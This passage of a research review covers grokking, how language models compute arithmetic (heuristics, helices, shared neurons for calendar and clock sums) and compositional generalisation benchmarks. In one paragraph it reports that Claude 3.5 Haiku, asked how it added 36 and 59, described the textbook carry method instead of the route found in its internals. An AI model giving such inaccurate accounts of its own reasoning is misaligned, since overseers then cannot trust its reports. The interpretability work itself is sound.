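In all these experiments, any structure was a by-product of training for correct answers. Sheppard and colleagues tried to promote it directly, by adding a second network that they call a unified factored organizer. It is an autoencoder that has to squeeze the first network's internal activity through a very narrow layer, in most cases only two units wide, and then rebuild it. The first network minimises

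loss on the task + λ × the second network's reconstruction error

so it is rewarded both for correct answers and for activity that the second network can compress. The idea is that activations which follow a regular pattern should be easier to compress than those of a network that treats every problem separately. The training program rescales the activations first, so that the first network can't reduce the error just by making them smaller.

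The second network trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, which in most of the experiments eventually narrows to 10% of the examples. If it trained on everything, it might adapt to the first network's irregularities instead of discouraging them.

Sheppard and colleagues first tested the method on the Picbreeder butterfly. With the second network, more hidden units showed symmetric patterns or the butterfly's main shape than after ordinary training. The improvement was unreliable because some random starting weights gave poor results and badly chosen settings gave poor pictures. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. One of them had many redundant units, so its patterns were regular but not unified.

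In the arithmetic experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on half of the division problems modulo 97. The second network could compress one component's behaviour across many problems, or a whole layer's behaviour on one problem. In either case it could work on the hidden units or on the attention weights, which control how much one position draws on another. The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, before the transformer first got at least 99% of the other problems right. It also gives the number of runs that succeeded if it was not all eight.

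| What the second network compresses | Selective | Trained on everything | Untrained | Selective, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight, many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 succeeded | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| One hidden unit, many problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 79,000 | 92,000 | 1 of 8 succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |
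| A layer's hidden units, one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
| No second network | 98,000 | – | – | 1,255,000 |

The best version reduced the median number of steps to grok from 98,000 to 8,000 with weight decay, and from 1.255 million to 11,000 without it. Each step takes more computation, because the second network has to run and usually train too. The researchers found the settings by trial and error, and chose a weight decay that made the baseline grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap, but tuning is unlikely to explain the hundredfold difference in the runs without weight decay.

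### Does regularity cause generalisation?

Because the experiment is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the observation that networks look tidier after they generalise. It shows that pressure towards compressible activity can make a network generalise sooner, but not that the second network helps by learning what good representations look like. When it compressed whole layers, an untrained second network with fixed random weights reduced the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 33,000 for attention and 41,000 for hidden units. Both times were shorter than with a second network trained on everything. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that even a random bottleneck forces the first network to vary in only a few shared ways across problems. If so, part of the benefit comes from a general restriction on the activations. Selective training roughly halved the time again for attention,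 but for hidden units it reduced the time only from 41,000 steps to 31,000.

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, used a simpler restriction, penalising variation in the activations outside a chosen number of main directions. In networks without attention, this brought grokking on modular addition forward from about 362,000 steps to 7,000. In transformers, Sheppard and colleagues found only about a twofold speedup from this method. The activations always collapsed into fewer dimensions before the network generalised, as we would expect if the collapse were a cause. But without the penalty, the collapse came after 15,000–25,000 steps and generalisation only after 250,000–500,000, so the collapse was far from sufficient. Starting the penalty very early, or allowing eight dimensions or fewer, made grokking slower and less predictable.

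Mehendale and Chopra reached the opposite conclusion about the network's weights, where they call compression a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their transformers memorised the training data within 250 steps and generalised between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The number of directions used by one of the main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after generalisation. Limiting that matrix to 16, 24 or 32 directions from the start never made generalisation happen earlier on average, although the finished solution needed at most 13. Limiting the matrix that encodes the input numbers prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs.

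The results are compatible because a mild, gradually introduced penalty on activations is different from a hard limit on weights throughout training. A network may need more directions while it learns a rule than the final rule uses. Together, the experiments support the narrow causal claim that some pressures towards simpler activations help small networks learn a rule, if a simple rule exists and the pressure doesn't stop them from learning. Modular division has an exceptionally regular solution, and nobody has yet shown that the same pressure would help with material that mixes rules and exceptions, as language does.

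### Grokking in language models

Grokking is hard even to define for a large language model. Most models are trained on each example about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so they don't go through a long period of repeated training on data they have already fitted. The training text also covers many subjects and contains near-duplicates of test questions. The paper's main finding, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that generalisation arrives at different times in different domains, often well after the training loss has stopped falling.

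Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used grammar for a more controlled test. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and found the shortest phrase that captures each contrast. They then used the model's exposure to these phrases in place of the usual split between training and validation data. Generalisation was delayed for all five grammatical phenomena they report. After generalisation, the directions for grammatical concepts better predicted which sentences were acceptable, but they occupied *more* dimensions. A fall in the number of dimensions is therefore not a general sign that a network has found a rule.

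Sheppard and colleagues suggest, much as Kumar and colleagues did, that fracture in language models may be concentrated in sparsely covered topics. The arithmetic results are consistent with this, because networks trained on less data take much longer to learn the rule. To support the idea that some topics are well organised, Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found smooth, low-dimensional arrangements of weekdays, colours and counts inside language models. But Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle. The circles in the addition network are better evidence because deleting them destroyed its ability to add. Studies of delayed generalisation in language models show when performance on new cases improves, but they have not found an algorithm whose growth would explain the improvement.

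## How language models do arithmetic, and whether they reuse one mechanism

The networks that grokked modular addition learned only that task, but a language model learns addition from ordinary text while also learning grammar, recipes and football scores. It may never arrive at a general method. Arithmetic is still the clearest place to look for one, because we know the ideal rule and because people add in many contexts, where a model could reuse one method or learn it again. The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they produce each sum in one step, without writing out any working.

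### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) move information about the numbers to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model, which process each position separately, then compute the answer. When the researchers fixed every other component at its average output, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

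About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron fires for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Several of these patterns apply to 226 − 68, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern.

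That figure is probably too high, because a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to count as a match. Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. Accuracy did not fall further, partly because other patterns still supported the right answer and partly because many neurons do not fire on sums where they should.

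Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually over training, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation, so addition and subtraction share only part of their mechanism.

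### Two routes to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that uses many sparse features, like those of an autoencoder, and mapped which active features influenced which others.

The model adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". On another, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough total only has to be right to within about five. The school method needs a carry because it adds the tens separately, whereas the model's rough total already includes the carry.

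When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column and left the tens unchanged. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The two routes are therefore partly separable, but the account doesn't predict every error. The substitute layers also reproduce the original activity with an error of about 22%, so the map is incomplete. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, which is the textbook method rather than the one in the trace.

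### Numbers on a helix

Starting from the numbers themselves instead of the neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a tidier picture. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, they could approximate the activations for a number a by multiplying a fixed matrix by nine quantities, which are a itself and

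cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As the number *a* increases, each sine and cosine pair moves around a circle while *a* moves along a line, and together they trace a helix. The model can then add by rotation, much as the small networks did. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is a turn of 36°, the angles are 216° and 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 sit. On the circle with period 100, each unit is a turn of 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum is 342°, the position of 95.

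To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activation for a number with the fitted helix. At the best layer, the real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34 over a run on the wrong number. The helix raised it by 7.21, the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

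They then followed the sum through the layers and found that layers 14 to 18 mostly read the helices for the two inputs and build one for their sum, which later layers turn into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix also did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models must represent something else about numbers that matters for those tasks.

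### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that fires only near the crest of a wave with period 10 in the sum a + b fires for sums that end in certain digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the rotation, while Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic about the answer's last digit.

The two routes in Claude also fit the helix rather well. On the large circle, 94, 95 and 96 are spaced only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise it gives only a rough total. The circle with period 10 spaces the same numbers 36° apart but puts 85 and 95 at the same point. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split, in which low-frequency waves approximate the size of the answer and high-frequency ones determine properties such as whether it is odd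 or even.

Researchers still dispute whether one scheme generates all the patterns. The same question came up over Othello-GPT's local rules, where a short description of the whole list would have been a sign of a real algorithm. For addition, the waves supply much of that description. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and lines, they kept about 75% of the performance those neurons provide. But that leaves about a quarter unexplained, and the Anthropic researchers found important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, that waves don't describe well. The neurons that fail to fire when they should are also hard to explain if the model simply rotates. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one of several methods.

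### Altering addition in one context and testing another

A model could use rotation for every sum and still have a separate set of circles for each kind, like an adding machine with one rule for money and another for distances. An engineer could test whether the machine has separate rules by altering a digit fact while watching only sums of money, then checking whether the same errors appear in sums of distances.

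The same test works on a network, with two precautions. It should include a task that needs no addition, because general damage would hurt performance in every context. Where possible, the change should also cause a particular wrong answer that was predicted in advance, because breaking whatever reads the numbers would also spoil both kinds of sum. Nobody ran such a test on GPT-3 when it counted pencils correctly and chickens wrongly.

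In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came close to running it in full on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. To answer the August question, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It doesn't move six steps around a circle, even though its activations for the months form one.

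A probe can read a circle of months at the word "August", but the model doesn't add with it. The model's errors already suggest this. For offsets of up to 24 months, it was right every time when the month number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it had to wrap past December. If it were adding on a circle, wrapping should be no harder. Feucht and colleagues also couldn't reliably find the circle at the last position in the prompt until layers 22 to 25, although the answer starts to form there at layer 18.

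To test whether the model reuses one mechanism, the researchers copied the part of its layer 18 state that carries the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If so, the model should answer "February", the 14th month counting from January, whatever the question. Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100, and none gave a month. The researchers had identified the part that carries the result separately for each task, so they had not tuned their method to make the transfer succeed.

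They then found 28 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that write strongly to the directions holding the result of ordinary addition. Every neuron that met the same standard for a calendar or clock task was among these 28, except one for hours. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons switched off | All others in that part of the layer switched off | Chance |
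|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Switching off 28 neurons chosen for ordinary addition greatly reduces accuracy on all four tasks, while switching off the thousands of others does much less harm. We would expect this result if the model had structured understanding. But the table includes no task without addition, so it can't show whether the damage is limited to addition. Accuracy also stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute.

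The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. No single neuron in the period-5 group encodes the sum, but the group's combined output points to the right place on the circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only those two neurons moves probability to the neighbouring answers, as expected if they help separate neighbours. Some neurons may also supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. On the clock task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. The trigonometric formulas for rotation require this kind of multiplication. On plain addition, both readings mix the two numbers, so the match to the formulas is less clear.

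Other results are less tidy. To steer the calendar answers by setting positions on the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and even then steering did not work well on some questions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the research from the company where many of the researchers are based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The model's numbering of weekdays is also strange. Transfers between weekdays and addition work best if Monday is 5, while steering works best if Saturday is 0.

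A model with a shared mechanism may not use it well. When the model wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", copying its state into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Accuracy on months also fell from 81% to 19% when the question was reworded to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth. So poor performance on one version of a problem is weak evidence that the model has a separate, worse method of addition for that version.

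Kumar and colleagues argue that a model which learns several subjects at once will build a separate method for each. Llama learned about sums, calendars and clocks from the same stream of text, yet these results show that it came to share a mechanism among them. Addition is extremely common, however, and the argument may hold better for rarer skills. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) also reports extensive sharing, in a small transformer. The researchers inserted a trained addition network into a larger untrained one, then trained the whole on addition and subtraction. Their result shows that training can reuse a good mechanism that is already there, which is easier than finding one while everything else is still being learned.

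### Training the circles directly

If the model uses the circles to add, improving them should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by training a small set of extra weights. The only training objective was to move the activations for the starting month and the number of months towards evenly spaced points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, with no reward for a correct month.

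Accuracy on questions with sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. Both kinds of training used only sums up to 24. Todd and colleagues then copied just the sharpened circles into the original model, and accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

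The circles are therefore a useful target for training, but cleaner circles alone don't produce better answers. Many of the original errors may have come from converting a sum into a month, which cleaner inputs would not fix. Training the circles may have changed something that this conversion also depends on.

The same method could be another test of reuse. If a model trained only on months also got better at weekdays and hours, that would be evidence that learning carries over between contexts, which Kumar and colleagues say doesn't happen in a fractured network.

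### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar structure in how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, a task not usually considered arithmetic. The model adds up the lengths of the words on the current line and represents the running character count as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist one such curve relative to another, which helps the model estimate how much room is left on the line.

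Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a manifold. According to Gurnee and colleagues, sparse autoencoders divide the curve among a family of features, each covering one section, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of a room. Someone who counted those features would conclude that the model had split one quantity into many pieces, but the pieces are sections of a single curve. Some of what looks like a set of separate rules may therefore come from the method used to describe the model.

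In their experiments, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues found that movement along a path in a model's activations corresponded closely to changes in its output. They point out that moving along even a neat curve could instead have changed the output in messy, unrelated ways. Todd and colleagues trained Llama towards an ideal helix for character counts, which reduced its average error in placing a line break from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

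Models don't represent every ordered quantity with such a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. They found simple curves when the model could read the quantity off the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning, the representations took up more dimensions or had no coherent shape. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found, for line breaks, that bigger models don't always count better. The neatest examples may be neat partly because researchers chose quantities that are easy to compute.

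### The same features in other texts and languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and it also activates in text where no sum is written out. In a table of astronomical observations, it activates when the model has to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. It also activates when the model has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count from 1959, so the year should be 1995. In a small test of whether the model reuses the feature here, Anthropic researchers replaced it with the one for 9 + 9. The model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as expected.

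However, the researchers found these texts by looking for places where the feature fires, so they would have missed any text in which the model adds 6 and 9 by some other means. The calendar experiments avoid this problem because the contexts were chosen before the search for shared neurons.

The same group asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for "small" and "opposite" were active in all three languages, along with others that depended on the language. When the group replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language in all three cases. So the model seems to use one mechanism for the relation between words and a separate one for the choice of language.

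The separation is only partial. The swap worked only at about six times the features' normal strength. Of 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified map for all three. The languages have much in common inside the model, but English is a partial default, since shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

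### Facts that work in only one direction

The results are less encouraging for stored facts than for shared procedures. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, the models were no more likely to give Barrington's name than a random one. They called this failure the reversal curse. GPT-4 had the same problem with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

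Gradient descent seems to have strengthened a one-way association between two people, from whichever name came first in the text to whichever came next. If a model stored the link once and used it wherever it applied, the order of the names would make little difference. A one-way association is what we would expect if performance depends on coverage, since far more texts start from Tom Cruise and mention his mother than the other way round. The models can easily reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt, so they have the general idea, and the failure is in how they store and retrieve what they learned in training.

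Models also often fail to carry through the consequences of an edited fact. Methods such as the one Meng and colleagues published in 2022 change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits in 2023 to see whether models also changed other answers that depended on the new fact. For example, a model edited to give someone a different mother should also change its answer about that person's siblings. The edited models often didn't make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

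Failed edits are harder to interpret than the reversal curse. The model may store several copies of a fact, and the edit may have changed only one. But the edit may also have forced a new output without changing the fact, in which case the failure is better evidence about the editing method than about the model. For example, a researcher who overwrote the word "February" just before Llama produced it would not have changed the sum of 14 in layer 18, and so shouldn't expect other answers to change.

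In 2025, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as the birthplace of someone's spouse. When the models did not write out the intermediate step, they could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. Most real facts appear in a model's training data in many texts and phrasings, while the invented ones came from a narrow set of examples. Tests that rely on newly added facts may therefore make a model's knowledge look more fragmented than it is on familiar subjects.

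## Whether more data and larger models bring compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation is success on combinations that never occurred in training, even though each of their parts did. For example, someone who has seen red squares, red circles and blue squares can recognise a blue circle. With 100 verbs, 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns, there are ten million three-word combinations, and no training set contains them all. The missing combinations should be easy for a network with structured understanding, but often hard for one that has learned a patchwork of rules.

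### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network has to translate 20,910 commands built from 13 words into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

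The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands translated 99.8% of the others correctly. A network trained on only 4% still reached about 93%. But random sampling left little in the test set that was new. Even with a 2% sample, every simple command in the test set (one without "and" or "after") had already occurred in training, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to combine simple commands it had already seen.

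In a harder test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. Accuracy was 90.3% in the same test with "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in context. In a third test, the networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need more. The best network got 20.8% right.

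Even the successful networks made strange errors. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. A general rule for "and" would work whatever it joined, so these errors suggest that the network had learned a patchwork of narrower rules instead.

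The "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had partly addressed the lack of evidence about "jump" by adding some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with general rules for "twice" and "around" should need only a few examples to apply them to "jump", so the gradual rise looks more like an effect of how many "jump" commands the training data covered.

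In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), some recurrent networks did find a compositional solution to a different task, but whether they did depended on seemingly minor factors such as the order of the training examples. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were still unsystematic.

### Larger sums than the training data contained

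Language models later showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested them on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each problem as a graph of small steps. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3, carries 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes 343. A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of steps.

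In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered most problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step of the calculation didn't change this. The researchers also ran 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, hoping for grokking, in which a model begins to generalise long after it has fit its training data, but the model still failed on larger problems.

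"Faith and Fate" concludes that the models match parts of a problem's computation graph to fragments seen in training. The models were more likely to succeed when the training data contained the same partial computations. When they got a multiplication wrong, they still got the last digit right. That digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to predict it without learning to multiply.

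Failure on large problems doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the right rule, because errors accumulate. A system that follows the right rule but gets each step right only 99% of the time will finish a 100-step problem without an error 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues make a version of this argument. But such errors would make accuracy decline gradually, whereas GPT-3's accuracy collapsed just outside its training range. They also don't easily explain the link between correct answers and familiar fragments. The results are good evidence that those models relied on a patchwork of such fragments, though the models are now several generations old.

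### Practising on new languages

Changing the training can overcome the "jump" problem without changing the type of network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of miniature languages. Each training episode gave it a few instructions in a new language, with their translations, and asked it to translate another. Because the meanings of the words kept changing, the transformer could lower its loss only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them.

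Twenty-five people took a similar test, with 14 examples to study and 10 instructions to translate. Their answers were correct under the language's rules 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the transformer. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. The transformer also made human-like errors, but the researchers had included typical human errors in its training data, at about the rate people make them. On SCAN's "jump" test, networks trained in a similar way had an error rate below 1%.

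This refutes the claim that a standard network can't be systematic, but it shows less about what ordinary training produces. The improvement on SCAN and a second benchmark, COGS, was for new words and new combinations of words, not for new sentence structures. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses the objection that networks of this kind never really leave their training distribution, because after practice with thousands of new words, one more is familiar in the relevant sense. The same could be true of people, who have also met many new words by the time they take such a test.

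### More pictures or more combinations

Lake and Baroni designed their training to teach composition, whereas the training of large models differs mostly in scale. Early evidence on whether size helps was discouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal statements of their meaning. When they fine-tuned language models, larger ones generalised no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

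"More data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or examples of more combinations. To separate the two, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape (*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, 2025). With n colours and n shapes, there are n² combinations. The training pictures showed each colour with k of the shapes and each shape with k of the colours.

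Quadrupling the number of pictures hardly helped when each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination. Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations. This is unsurprising because if every red object is a square, a network can name the colour from the shape alone, and more pictures of red squares won't correct it. But the problem persisted when each value appeared in two combinations. On coloured digits, for example, the networks named familiar combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78% on unseen ones. Adding combinations, or more colours and shapes, improved the results much more than adding pictures.

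The classifiers' activations changed as well. Representations have additive structure when the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts:

u(blue circle) = u(blue) + u(circle)

Suppose a model represents a red square as (1, 2), a red circle as (1, 5) and a blue square as (4, 2). If the structure is additive, changing a square into a circle always adds (0, 3), so a blue circle must be (4, 5), and a classifier can recognise it without having seen one. Adding word vectors alone would give "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" the same vector, so sentences also need something like Smolensky's roles.

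Uselis and colleagues found three stages as the share of combinations in the training data grew.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a linear probe for the two properties | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Strong (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

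In the middle stage, a probe could read both properties perfectly, although the network often failed on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others if the representations are perfectly additive and their parts point in sufficiently independent directions. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means learning from 20 combinations out of 100. But the networks became strongly additive only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations, which left few to generalise to. They failed even though the researchers gave them an advantage by using the test set to choose the best version of each network.

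In a related experiment on robot learning, success on unseen commands fell from 85.1% to 29% when the vocabulary shrank from six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns to four, four and three. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) attributes this to the smaller range of combinations. But the robot always trained on a third of the possible commands, so shrinking the vocabulary also cut the number of training commands from 60 to 16.

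### A case where scale is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic result with artificial tasks built from M modules. Each module is a table of weights. A task selects up to K modules, scales each by a factor between 0.5 and 1, and adds them to make a small network. A second network is trained to predict the small network's output from an input and a description of the task. This second network is a plain stack of layers with nothing in its design to favour composition.

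Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of ways to choose 3 of them from 560 to 4,960, so a network that memorises every combination has about nine times as many to learn. Redhardt and colleagues proved that there is a general solution in which the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find this solution, but in their experiments it often came close. They held out as many as 99.9% of the tasks, and performance on these improved as the number of tasks and the size of the network grew. The number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

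In the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, larger networks generalised better, although they also had more capacity to memorise. In the arithmetic experiments on grokking, larger networks tended to memorise sooner. But those networks were trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, whereas Redhardt and colleagues drew new inputs for each task throughout training.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Uselis and colleagues, whose classifiers needed to train on most of the combinations. Part of the explanation is that a small share of a large set of combinations can still show each part in many settings. If a network trains on 1,000 tasks that each use three of 16 modules, each module appears in about 188 tasks on average. If a classifier trains on three colours, each paired with two shapes, each colour appears in only two settings.

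The training tasks also have to link the modules together. Suppose that red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with stars and triangles. If the vectors are additive, one could add any vector v to red and blue and subtract it from square and circle, and every combination in the training data would stay the same:

(red + v) + (square − v) = red + square

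But the prediction for a red star would change by v, so the training data can't determine the right answer. Redhardt and colleagues proved a result of this kind for their tasks, and the networks did badly when the modules fell into separate groups. They also did worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

The July 2025 paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization* had been renamed *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* by October, and the weaker title fits its results better.

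When the networks did generalise, a linear probe could identify from their activations which modules a new task used. With 16 modules and three per task, the probe's R² was between 0.90 and 0.99. The probe also worked when the task was described only by example inputs and outputs. A linear probe applied directly to those examples recovered nothing, so the network itself must have computed which modules the task used. Networks with more decodable modules also generalised better.

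Some decodability is inevitable, because a network can't solve most new tasks correctly without distinguishing them. It is more informative that the information was linearly decodable, which the task did not require. The researchers didn't edit the activations to check that the network uses the directions their probe found, so, as is usual with probing, the evidence doesn't show that it does.

### Why a network might keep its factors apart

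Counting dimensions suggests one reason for separate representations. Suppose a model has to keep track of two hidden switches, each of which may be on or off. It could store a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers, because the four must add up to 1. Or it could store one probability for each switch, which takes two. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call the first a joint representation and the second a factored one. For factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N possible states,

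joint dimensions = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1

factored dimensions = (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

For five factors with three states each, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. For ten such factors, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

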